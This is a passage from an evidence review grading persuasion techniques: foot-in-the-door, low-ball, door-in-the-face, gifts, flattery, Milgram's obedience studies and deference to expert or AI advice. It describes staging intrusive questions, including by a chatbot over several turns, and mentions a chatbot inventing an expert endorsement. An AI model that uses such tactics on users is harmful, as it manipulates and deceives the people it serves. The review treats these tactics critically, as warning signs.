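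The licensing half of this evidence is the weaker one, with a grade of mixed. The best-known experiment reported an effect of d = 0.87, but a large multi-site replication found only 0.15. Other replications found no effect, and in one, people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity, the reverse of licensing. Two earlier meta-analyses estimated an average effect of just over 0.3, but they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. When Kuper and Bott reanalysed those data with better checks for publication bias, the average shrank, possibly to zero.

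### Staged requests for personal data

An online form can use the foot-in-the-door technique by asking for a customer's first name, then an email address, and only several pages later for their income and identity number. *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments that measured what people actually disclosed, one with a financial technology company and one in a Facebook community of university alumni. People disclosed significantly more when the questions were in ascending order of intrusiveness, and also when they were spread over several pages.

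Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2020), in *A digital foot-in-the-door*, had already reported an experiment on the same two mechanisms with a digital banking start-up, and found that the staged form also turned more visitors into active users. The two company experiments are so alike in setting and design that it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence. Hornik and Zaig (1991) also found that asking milder personal questions first produced a double-digit rise in people's readiness to answer intrusive telephone questions, such as those about income or pornography.

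These results suggest that staging can work without a good cause, but they don't show that commitment is the reason. A form that opens by demanding bank details may frighten people off, and someone who has filled in four pages may finish the fifth to avoid wasting the effort. For a person judging a sign-up form, or a chatbot that gathers the same details over several turns, the order of the questions matters more than why it works. The warning sign is a series of increasingly sensitive questions, the most sensitive of which would have put many people off if asked at the start.

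The evidence for foot-in-the-door is mixed overall. For unpaid, prosocial requests, pooled studies suggest that it raises compliance by about 15 to 19 percentage points from a 30% baseline. If publication bias has doubled that estimate, the true gain is 8 or 9 points. Studies of commercial requests have conflicting results. Three of four direct replications of the original study failed.

### Low-ball

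A car dealer agrees on a price with a customer, goes to see the manager, and returns to say that the car will cost $500 more. This is the low-ball technique. It differs from foot-in-the-door in that it involves only one request, whose terms get worse after the customer agrees but before the sale is complete. That change makes it the easiest of the commitment techniques to spot.

*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published studies. When requesters used the technique, 53.7% of people complied, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms from the start. (The rows of the paper's table add up to slightly larger groups than the printed totals, which would make the rates 52.6% and 31.8%.) The odds ratio of 2.41 would raise the volunteer's donors from 30 to 51.

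These figures come from adding together the participants in all the studies, which can mislead when the studies have different baselines and unequal groups. Averaging the gap within each study gives almost the same answer, 22 points. Guéguen co-wrote three of the 19 studies, and without them the totals are about 54% against 34%.

Publication bias is a bigger worry. Burger and Caputo searched only for journal articles and did not correct for this bias. The average gain was about 15 points in the four studies with more than 100 participants and 24 in the 15 smaller ones. We would expect this gap if bias had inflated the small studies' results, though the larger studies still show a gain.

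The size of the price rise seems to matter a great deal. In a 1989 study, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked people for $2 for the American Cancer Society, either directly or in two steps. Of those asked for the full $2 at once, 26.3% gave. Starting at $1.50 and then asking for another 50 cents raised this to 40.5%, but starting at $1 lowered it to 18.9% and starting at 50 cents lowered it to 10.8%. Burger and Caputo combined the five studies in which the final cost was at least 50% higher than the first. Compliance was 27.6% with low-ball and 35.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four studies in which low-ball failed to raise compliance were among these five. People may take a large increase for a trick, or the first price may make the second look excessive.

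Why it works is less clear. People may feel committed to the action, to the person they promised, or to looking reliable. In two experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the higher price, which suggests that it matters whom people promised. In two others, fewer people accepted the higher price when the requester interrupted them before they could say yes aloud. This suggests that people want to look reliable, but stating a commitment publicly also tends to strengthen it. Burger and Caputo think all three kinds of commitment probably contribute.

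Low-ball also gets a mixed grade, although it is the more likely of the two techniques to work. For small increases, the evidence is fairly consistent, and the gain would exceed the 10-point threshold even if the true effect were half the published one. The technique lacks the formal correction and the large preregistered test that a higher grade requires.

### Does inconsistency change beliefs?

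Both techniques are about compliance. The stronger claim that acting against one's opinions changes them comes from cognitive dissonance theory. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that inconsistent thoughts are unpleasant and that people will change an attitude to relieve the discomfort. In the usual test, called induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Those who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so if the theory is right, their opinions should move further towards the essay's position than the others' do.

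Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported such a result in 1983, with an effect of d = 2.40. Each group had ten people, so only a d above roughly 0.9 would have been significant.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test based on that experiment in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and a journal approved the plan before data collection began. In nearly all the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and wanted arguments. One group was reminded that taking part was "completely up to you" and given a form to sign, then wrote in favour of the rise. A second group was told to write the same essay. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Everyone then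 rated the fee rise from 1 to 9.

Students who received the reminder felt freer to decline the essay, as intended. They rated their freedom at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 among students instructed to write it. But the reminder had no effect on their opinions. Average support for the fee rise was 2.60 in the free group and 2.66 in the instructed group (d = −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04). The result didn't vary significantly between laboratories, some of which had found the classic effect before.

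Students who had argued for the fee rise did end up slightly less opposed to it than those who had written about other policies, who averaged 2.14 (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). This could be dissonance without any role for choice, or it could equally be self-persuasion, in which people spend five minutes thinking up reasons and find some of them convincing. Those who had argued for the rise also reported more discomfort and inner conflict, as Festinger would expect. Yet among those who had been free to refuse, students who felt worse about the essay tended to be less favourable to the fee rise afterwards. That correlation fits poorly with the idea that people relieve discomfort by changing their minds, although Vaidis and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to test the role of emotion.

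Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that the instructed group had felt too free, since its average rating of freedom was near the middle of the scale and higher than in a selection of earlier experiments. The study may therefore have compared two groups that both experienced dissonance. A second team of critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote in favour of the fee rise, those who felt freer had also changed their attitudes more.

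In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) concede that perceived choice was unusually high. They reply that nine earlier studies reported even higher levels in their low-choice groups, and researchers still counted those studies as support for the theory. The correlation in the reanalysis might also arise because students with strong views on fees both resisted changing them and felt less free while arguing the opposite.

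The two objections are also hard to combine. If more freedom produces steadily more attitude change, raising perceived freedom by two points out of nine should have had some effect, and it had none. The first objection therefore holds only if there is a threshold that the instructed students had already crossed, and researchers have never agreed on whether such a threshold exists. An experiment with several levels of choice could settle this.

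Weaknesses in the earlier evidence make it harder to give dissonance theory the benefit of the doubt. Sleegers and colleagues list just over 100 previous induced-compliance experiments, most with 10 to 25 people per condition and none preregistered. They don't claim to have refuted the theory, which researchers have also tested in other ways.

The evidence does not support the claim that people change their view more when they freely choose to argue against it than when they are told to. It does support a small effect of writing the arguments at all. The effect's d of 0.26 is almost exactly at the 10-point line, but its lower limit is below that line, and the average student who had just argued for higher fees still firmly opposed them.

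## Reciprocity and liking

Unlike the commitment techniques, which start by getting a person to agree to something, door-in-the-face starts with a request that the person refuses. Cialdini thinks it works through reciprocity, because the smaller request that follows looks like a concession and people feel they ought to make one in return.

The sign to look for is an opening request that the requester can't have expected anyone to grant, followed immediately by a much smaller one. Ordinary haggling is different because a seller who opens high would gladly accept that price.

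### The zoo trip

Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in 1975. In the best-known experiment, research assistants stopped students at Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. One group of students had first refused a request to work at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years.

The study had two control groups. One heard only the zoo request, which shows how many students would have agreed anyway. The other first heard a different request about as small as the zoo trip, to test whether two requests in a row wear people down or a longer conversation makes it awkward to walk off. If either were true, a small first request should work as well as a large one.

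Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne. Readers' notes on Hypothesis (2021), a site for annotating articles, reproduce the rates from both studies:

| What people heard before the zoo request | Agreed, 1975 | Agreed, Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| The large request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
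| A similarly small request | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The original evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. Genschow, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, says the 1975 study had 72 students. With 24 in each group, the percentages mean that 13 students agreed after refusing the large request and eight agreed in each control group. Even if we combine the two control groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

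The Cologne result is better evidence. In the most useful comparison, with people who heard only the zoo request, the gain was 13 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 26. For the supermarket volunteer, that would mean going from 30 donors to 42 or 43. The researchers left out anyone who had agreed to the large request, which removed the most willing people from one group only and probably made the technique look slightly weaker than it was.

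Most participants were female students, and the study could include only people who stopped to talk. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other replication of the 1975 study.

### Agreeing and acting

Many other experiments have used the technique with different requests. The 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley, Anker and Aloe found an average r of .126 for verbal compliance and .052 for behavioural compliance, the latter not statistically significant. From a 30% baseline, those correlations correspond to compliance rates of 42% and 35%. The University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) summed up the finding by saying people agree to the request but are much less likely to hand over the cash.

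The newer *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) has more data, with 89 comparisons for verbal compliance and 53 for behavioural compliance. The average effects are r = .14 for verbal compliance and r = .08 for behavioural compliance, both statistically significant. Effects of this size would raise a 30% baseline to about 43.5% for agreeing to the request and 37.6% for carrying it out.

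The gap is again only weak evidence that the extra people who agree don't follow through. Suppose 30% of people agree to a plain request and half of them keep their word, so 15% act. If door-in-the-face raises agreement to 43.5% and half of those people also keep their word, about 22% act. Agreement and action have risen by the same proportion, but r is about .09 for action compared with .14 for agreement, because the same proportional gain produces a smaller correlation when the outcome is rarer. A behavioural r of .08 is therefore close to what we would expect if people who agree after door-in-the-face are about as reliable as anyone else. This is only a plausibility check, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments. The behavioural figure is still the better one for planning how many volunteers will turn up.

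The effect on verbal compliance was larger among students, and larger when few people would have agreed to the plain request. The effect on behaviour was larger for requests for money than for time. It has also grown over the years, which is unusual because early studies in this literature tend to report the largest effects. Later researchers may have used better scripts, or their failures may have been less likely to be published.

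Door-in-the-face can also fail with some groups even when it works on average. UT Austin News' *Popular 'Door-in-the-Face' Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes research by Henderson and Burgoon with 710 people. The technique did no better than a plain request among people who were thinking concretely, and did worse among those thinking abstractly.

### Concession, guilt or duty

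Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) pointed out that the second request is easier to grant than the first and also looks like a personal concession. The effect may therefore come from contrast rather than reciprocity, because two hours at the zoo seem trivial next to two years at a detention centre. Another of the 1975 experiments tested this. Half of the students who had refused the large request agreed to the zoo trip, compared with a quarter of those who had only heard both options described. Most researchers have since rejected the contrast explanation.

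If people are returning a concession, it should matter who made it. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), Snyder and Cunningham had a different organisation make the second request. Of the people who had first received a large request, 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of a control group. They had predicted this from self-perception theory, since people who have just refused to help may conclude that they aren't the helpful type. The 2012 meta-analysis also found that the technique's effect depended on whether the same person made both requests. This fits the concession explanation, but guilt could also explain it, because people may want to make amends to the person they turned down.

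The theory also predicts that bigger concessions have bigger effects, but reviewers have disagreed about whether they do. A reanalysis of existing experiments found correlations of .35, .55 and .68 between the size of the concession and the size of the effect, based on only 25, 12 and nine comparisons. Critics reply that other findings on concession size contradict the theory, and that its supporters have stated it so loosely that it is unclear what would refute it.

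The guilt explanation has partial support. In a series of three experiments, people felt guiltier about refusing a good cause than about refusing other requests, as the theory predicts, but saying yes to the second request didn't reduce their guilt. The theory could still be right if people say yes because they expect to feel better, even if they don't, and the third experiment gave some support for this version.

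The third explanation, social responsibility, is that people feel they ought to help someone who needs it. *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face: It's helping, not bargaining* (2000), by Tusing and Dillard, asked 78 people to judge how well helping and bargaining described four door-in-the-face exchanges, and another 80 to compare one exchange with other situations. Both groups saw the exchanges as more like helping than bargaining. But they were judging from outside, and how people describe a situation may not show why they would comply. In a later experiment, friends tended to see the exchange as helping, while strangers saw it as negotiation. Compliance rates in that experiment mostly fitted the concession theory.

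The replication by Genschow and colleagues seems to be weaker evidence for reciprocity than they suggest. The control with two small requests is evidence against the idea that any first request would work, but people who refuse a two-year commitment might also agree to the next request out of guilt or a sense of duty.

The choice of theory matters most for sales. Few people feel guilty about refusing to buy something or feel a duty to help the seller, so if the technique works through guilt or duty, it should be weak outside good causes. The 2012 meta-analysis found a clear effect for prosocial requests, but the difference between these and other requests wasn't statistically significant, so the technique's commercial value remains uncertain.

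Door-in-the-face gets a mixed grade because the evidence is good that it gets people to agree to a request, but less clear that it gets them to follow through. Its direct replication succeeded, which makes its case stronger than foot-in-the-door's in that respect. If publication bias has doubled the pooled estimates, the technique raises agreement by about 7 percentage points and follow-through by about 4.

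### Gifts before the request

A more direct use of reciprocity is to give people something they didn't ask for and then make a request. Charities do this by mailing a gift with their appeal. The gift costs the recipient nothing and is too much trouble to send back.

Falk (2004), in *Charitable Giving as a Gift Exchange*, tested this with a children's charity. The charity sent 9,846 Christmas letters, mainly to addresses in Zurich, to raise money for schools for street children in Dhaka. One random third of the letters contained no gift, another contained one postcard with an envelope, and the last contained four of each. The letters described the cards as a gift from the children of Dhaka that people could keep or pass on.

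Without a gift, 12% of recipients donated. One card raised this to 14%, and four cards raised it to 21%. With the same odds ratios, the volunteer would go from 30 donors to about 34 with one card or 45 with four. Excluding donations above 500 Swiss francs, the letters with four cards brought in 40,877 francs, compared with 24,673 for those without a gift. People who had received four cards gave slightly less in the next mailing, but the drop was small compared with the gain.

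Falk considered whether the cards had only drawn attention to the appeal, and argued that four cards would attract little more attention than one. But four cards make a thicker envelope, which might attract more attention, and the experiment can't separate this effect from reciprocity. It does establish that the gift increased donations through one or both, which is what a fundraiser needs to know.

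Gifts that increase donations don't necessarily pay for themselves. In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, Eckel, Herberich and Meer (2016) sent appeals to 140,642 Texas A&M alumni who had recently graduated or hadn't donated the year before. Some letters included a leather or plastic luggage tag, while others promised one in return for a donation. The promise had no clear effect, but the tags sent with the letter increased donations, and leather tags attracted more donors than plastic ones.

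But the tags cost more than they brought in. NBER's *Does 'Gift Exchange' Increase Charitable Giving?* (2017) reports a loss of almost $3 for each letter with a leather tag and $0.70 for each with a plastic one, compared with a gain of $0.26 for each letter that offered no gift. The main reason is the low response rate, which was below 0.5% in the control group, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Donor Premiums Are No Substitute for Relationship Building, Study Confirms*. At 0.5%, each donation has to pay for 200 gifts. Falk's charity, by contrast, had cheap postcards and a list of people who often gave.

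The advance gifts worked better than the promised ones, as reciprocity would predict, since nobody owes anything for a gift they haven't received. But nearly two thirds of the donors offered a tag chose to take it, so some may simply have wanted one. Laboratory experiments have found that thank-you gifts can increase donations to charities people don't care much about, but either don't affect or reduce donations to charities they already like.

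In both field trials, unsolicited gifts attracted donors, but the trials had conflicting results on whether gifts raise money after costs. The size of the effect also varies too much to rely on a single figure.

### Flattery, similarity and mimicry

Of the principles of persuasion, liking has the widest gap between its popularity and the evidence for it. Persuaders try to get someone to like them by complimenting the person, mentioning things they have in common, or copying the person's words and gestures. A compliment or a mention of something in common deserves suspicion when it comes just before a request and has nothing to do with it.

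There is reasonable evidence that flattery makes people like the flatterer. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled 69 studies and found that flattery worked better on the person being flattered than on onlookers, and worse when the ulterior motive was obvious. Fewer studies have tested whether flattery gets people to do things. Grant, Fabrigar and Lim (2010) found in *Exploring the Efficacy of Compliments as a Tactic for Securing Compliance* that it can, but their results suggested that people complied out of reciprocity, perhaps because they treated the compliment as a small gift.

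The evidence on similarity has the same weakness. *Is Actual Similarity Necessary for Attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) pooled 313 studies and found a correlation of .47 between similarity and attraction. In existing relationships, only perceived similarity predicted attraction. A persuader may therefore need only to seem similar, but these studies measured attraction rather than compliance.

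Burger, Messian and colleagues (2004) measured compliance directly in *What a Coincidence!*. They led some students to believe they shared a birthday with a stranger, who then asked for comments on an eight-page essay. Of these students, 62.2% (23 of 37) agreed, compared with 34.2% (13 of 38) of the others. The difference is 28 percentage points, but because the groups were small, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 50. In another of their experiments, a shared fingerprint type made a large difference only when the students believed the type was rare.

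Influence at Work illustrates liking with a study of MBA students negotiating with each other. About 55% reached a deal when told to get straight down to business, and 90% did so when they first exchanged personal information and found something in common. The comparison can't isolate the effect of similarity, because the second group had also spent time getting acquainted. Agreeing on a deal that suits both sides is also different from giving in to someone's request.

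Mimicry has the weakest support. In *The Chameleon Effect* (1999), Chartrand and Bargh reported that people liked a partner more when the partner discreetly copied their posture and movements. Hale and Hamilton (2016) tested this more strictly in *Testing the Relationship Between Mimicry, Trust and Rapport in Virtual Reality Conversations*, using computer-controlled characters that copied people's head and body movements. Their first experiment, with 50 participants, found greater rapport with the characters that mimicked. The second, which was preregistered and had 40 participants, found no effect on rapport or trust. A study that small can't rule out a modest effect, and results with virtual characters may not hold for waiters or salespeople. Guéguen's field experiments on mimicry are hard to rely on because of the doubts about his other work.

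Flattery and similarity are rated mixed because the evidence that they increase liking is much better than the evidence that they increase compliance. The evidence does not support mimicry.

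## Authority

A persuader can use authority by giving orders or by giving expert advice. An employee may obey a manager's order to backdate an invoice even while knowing that it is wrong. Expert advice, such as a pharmacist's warning against mixing two medicines, is usually worth following. The two need separate grades, although Cialdini's list puts them under one principle.

An order is suspect if the person giving it offers no reasons and brushes questions aside. So is an appeal to expertise based on a title or uniform that has nothing to do with the claim or that nobody can check.

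### Milgram's experiment

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known study of orders at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes the first version. Forty men from the New Haven area volunteered for what they thought was research on memory, and received $4.50 just for turning up. Each met an experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered accountant who was posing as another volunteer. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The session then went as follows:

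1. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher received a real 45-volt shock as a sample.
2. The teacher sat at a fake shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The labels began at "Slight Shock" and went up to "Danger: Severe Shock", followed by "XXX" for the last two switches.
3. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. For each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and press the next switch up. The learner got about three answers in four wrong.
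4. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.
5. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four set "prods". He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required it, then that it was essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

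In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2% would reach the maximum. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered, and three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter. This distress is the main reason to think the orders overrode their judgement.

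### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and most retellings mention only a few. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 in which obeying meant going up to 450 volts. Overall, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) did so, but the rate varied enormously:

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
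| Learner cries out from the next room (standard version) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves, with a phone number for questions | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
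| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The teachers in the bottom row are the closest to a control group, since nobody ordered them to increase the shocks. Compared with them, the standard version raised the rate by 60 percentage points. The same odds ratio would raise the supermarket volunteer's donors from 30 in a hundred to about 97, but that figure is meaningless in practice because a volunteer has no power to give shoppers orders.

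Prestige seems to matter less than textbooks suggest. When Milgram moved his study from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people (47.5%) obeyed. In the matching version at Yale, 65% obeyed, but in a second run with different actors, only 50% did. The drop in Bridgeport could therefore easily be due to chance or the actors, and Haslam and colleagues found no significant effect of the setting. In another version, the experimenter left and put an apparent fellow volunteer in charge, and 11 of 20 people still went to 450 volts. A clear and consistent instruction to go on mattered more than prestige.

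### Later repeats

Nobody can repeat the full experiment today, because ethics committees won't approve putting unsuspecting people under that much stress. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*, explains how little protection the original participants had. Milgram introduced no medical screening, even after several of them warned that the strain was dangerous, and one later reported a mild heart attack. About 600 people went home believing they had given real shocks, and one checked the obituaries for the learner's name.

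In 2009, Jerry Burger published a replication of Milgram's experiment with added safeguards for participants. Elms (2009), once Milgram's research assistant, counts it among the first published attempts at a close replication in the United States for decades. Burger screened out people who might react badly, told the rest repeatedly that they could leave, and ended the session at the tenth switch, 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out in the version Burger copied. Of Milgram's 40 participants in that version, 33 continued past this point, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went on to the end.

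In Burger's main group, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment. Chance could explain the difference. Another 30 people first watched someone posing as a fellow teacher refuse, and 19 of them (63%) were still ready to continue.

Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues ran a similar shortened test in Poland, reported in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015*. According to SPSP, the society behind the journal that published the paper, 80 people aged 18 to 69 took part, and 90% pressed all ten buttons.

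Two of the same researchers later tested whether people obey less if they have actually taught the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, had 40 participants spend about eight minutes helping the learner memorise syllables, while another 40 only tested him. Of those who had taught him, 77.5% went to 150 volts, compared with 90% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experimenter had to prod participants more often if they had taught the learner.

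These studies are good evidence that most people will still obey up to 150 volts. If 79% of those who reach that point would continue to the end, as in Milgram's version, the rates of full obedience would be about 55% for Burger's group and 71% for the Polish group in 2017. Testing these estimates would require running the rest of the experiment.

### Criticisms and replies

Milgram's published procedure allowed only four set prods, but Haslam and colleagues note that on the tapes the experimenter often went beyond them. Some people who should have counted as refusing may have continued because of this extra pressure. The psychologist David Kaposi studied recordings of 140 sessions for The Open University's *'Please continue'*. The experimenter used "Please continue" nearly three times as often as the other three prods combined, and people almost always continued after hearing it. They tended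 to leave when the experimenter argued with them.

The experimenter mostly argued with participants who were already resisting, so we can't conclude that arguing made people leave. Similarly, participants heard the fourth prod, the only outright command, when they had just refused three times. The fact that it always failed therefore doesn't establish the popular claim that Milgram's participants weren't obeying orders at all.

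A more serious criticism is that many participants didn't believe the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) analyses an unpublished study by one of Milgram's assistants. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that these people were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

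Dolan also quotes Perry's finding that 56% of Milgram's participants defied the experimenter at some point. This is a fair correction of the popular story, but it doesn't undermine the standard result, because the figure includes the versions of the experiment in which obedience was low.

In his defence, Milgram reported that 80.1% of participants later said the shocks were definitely or probably real. Both sides rely on what people said after the session, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue that disbelief can't easily explain how people behaved in the experiments and replications, or how they described the experience. It is also hard to see why someone who thought the whole thing was fake would tremble and stutter. Doubt probably raised the obedience rate, but nobody can now work out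 by how much.

Researchers also disagree about why the believers obeyed. Milgram thought they entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as carrying out somebody else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. But when Milgram asked participants to divide the responsibility, the obedient ones assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves.

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) developed the main rival theory, engaged followership. It holds that people do harm willingly when they think it serves a good cause, in this case science (Jarrett, 2017, *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not*). This would explain why a polite "Please continue" worked.

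The theory has done badly in recent tests. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they were told the study was commercial market research. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026), participants gave real, mildly painful shocks, which removes the problem of participants doubting that the shocks are real. People who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as people who didn't. The researchers measured identification instead of assigning it at random, so other differences between the groups could have hidden an effect.

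Kaposi and David Sumeghy published an analysis of 136 recordings in 2026. According to *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026), they checked whether teachers carried out all five steps of the memory test each time, from reading the question to giving the correct answer. No fully obedient teacher did so throughout. On average, obedient teachers broke the rules in 48.4% of their turns, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually quit. Most often, they read the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it.

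People devoted to a memory study wouldn't behave that way. But the gap between those who finished and those who quit may partly reflect how long each group stayed. Teachers in general broke more rules as the learner's protests grew louder, and those who quit missed the later part of the session. Panic would also produce many of the same errors.

Fear of a confrontation may be a better explanation. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a calculation by Raphaël Künstler that compares versions of the experiment by whether people had to defy the experimenter openly to stop. Where they did, 54.61% completed the experiment on average, compared with 11.25% where they didn't. The versions differed in other ways too, but the explanation fits the sharp drop in obedience when the experimenter left the room.

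### Nurses and doctors

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether hospital nurses would follow a doctor's order that broke the rules. An unknown "Dr Smith" telephoned 22 nurses and told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, which was actually a harmless placebo. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital policy didn't allow doctors to order drugs by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses were on their way to give it when the researchers stopped them.

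Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson objected that the nurses in an earlier experiment didn't know the drug and had no chance to consult anyone. In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), they tested an order for Valium, a familiar drug, at about three times the normal dose. The order came in the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 complied.

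Compliance was 95% in one study and 11% in the other. Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, we can't tell which change mattered most. Knowing the drug probably helped nurses refuse a great deal more often. A nurse who has never heard of Astroten may assume that the doctor knows better than the label. Complying would then reflect misplaced trust in expertise as much as obedience.

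The evidence on obedience to orders is mixed. Most people obey in the laboratory, and independent teams have replicated that result up to 150 volts. But the modern studies lacked a control group that received no orders, and the two hospital studies had conflicting results. Anyone assessing a real situation will learn more by asking whether people can consult someone else and refuse without causing a scene.

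### The weight of an expert's word

With expert advice, a person can go wrong by deferring too little as well as too much. Suppose that someone combines their own estimate with an adviser's, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination puts this weight on the advice:

w = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

where v₁ is the variance of the person's own errors and v₂ the variance of the adviser's. If both are equally accurate, the advice should get half the weight. If the adviser's error variance is a quarter as large, it should get 80%.

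In *Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research* (1993), Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell pooled experiments that varied who delivered a message. Among studies with significant results, the source explained 9% of the variation in persuasion on average, and expertise had a larger effect than the other characteristics they compared. The 9% figure is equivalent to an r of .30, which would raise the supermarket volunteer's donors from 30 to about 60. The average leaves out non-significant results, so it is better treated as an upper limit.

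Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues ran a much stronger test in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (2022). They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries profound-sounding nonsense attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. About 76% rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. The same odds ratio would raise a 30% baseline to about 53%. The study had no anonymous source for comparison, so some of the gap between scientist and guru may come from distrust of gurus.

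Expertise seems to matter most when people have little reason to think for themselves. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students about a proposal for a new compulsory exam. The source's expertise swayed students more if they wouldn't have to take the exam, and the quality of the arguments swayed them more if they would. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern.

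There is good evidence that people find a statement more believable when it comes from an expert. Wilson and Sherrell's average needs a correction for publication bias, but the result from 24 countries doesn't depend on that average. There is less evidence about whether people act on what the expert says. Expertise is also easy to fake, as when a chatbot invents an expert endorsement.

### Advice from an AI

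Researchers measure reliance on advice by how far people move their estimates towards it. If someone first guesses that a stranger weighs 60 kilograms, hears an estimate of 80 and settles on 69, they have moved 9 of the 20 kilograms towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had people guess a person's weight from a photograph, then revise their guess after seeing advice. The advice was identical, but on average people moved 45% of the way toward it when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. If the advice was at least as accurate as their own guesses, they should have moved at least halfway, so the people who thought it came from an algorithm were closer to the right adjustment, even though their response looks like undue deference to a machine.

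Other experiments found the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde varied only the label on medical advice. Participants thought the advice was less reliable and were less willing to follow it when they believed an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor.

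People can still rely too much on an AI when doing real work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) gave business consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4, then a leading model, tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The experiment didn't test equally bad advice from a colleague, so it doesn't show whether the consultants deferred to the model because it was an AI or would have accepted any confident answer.

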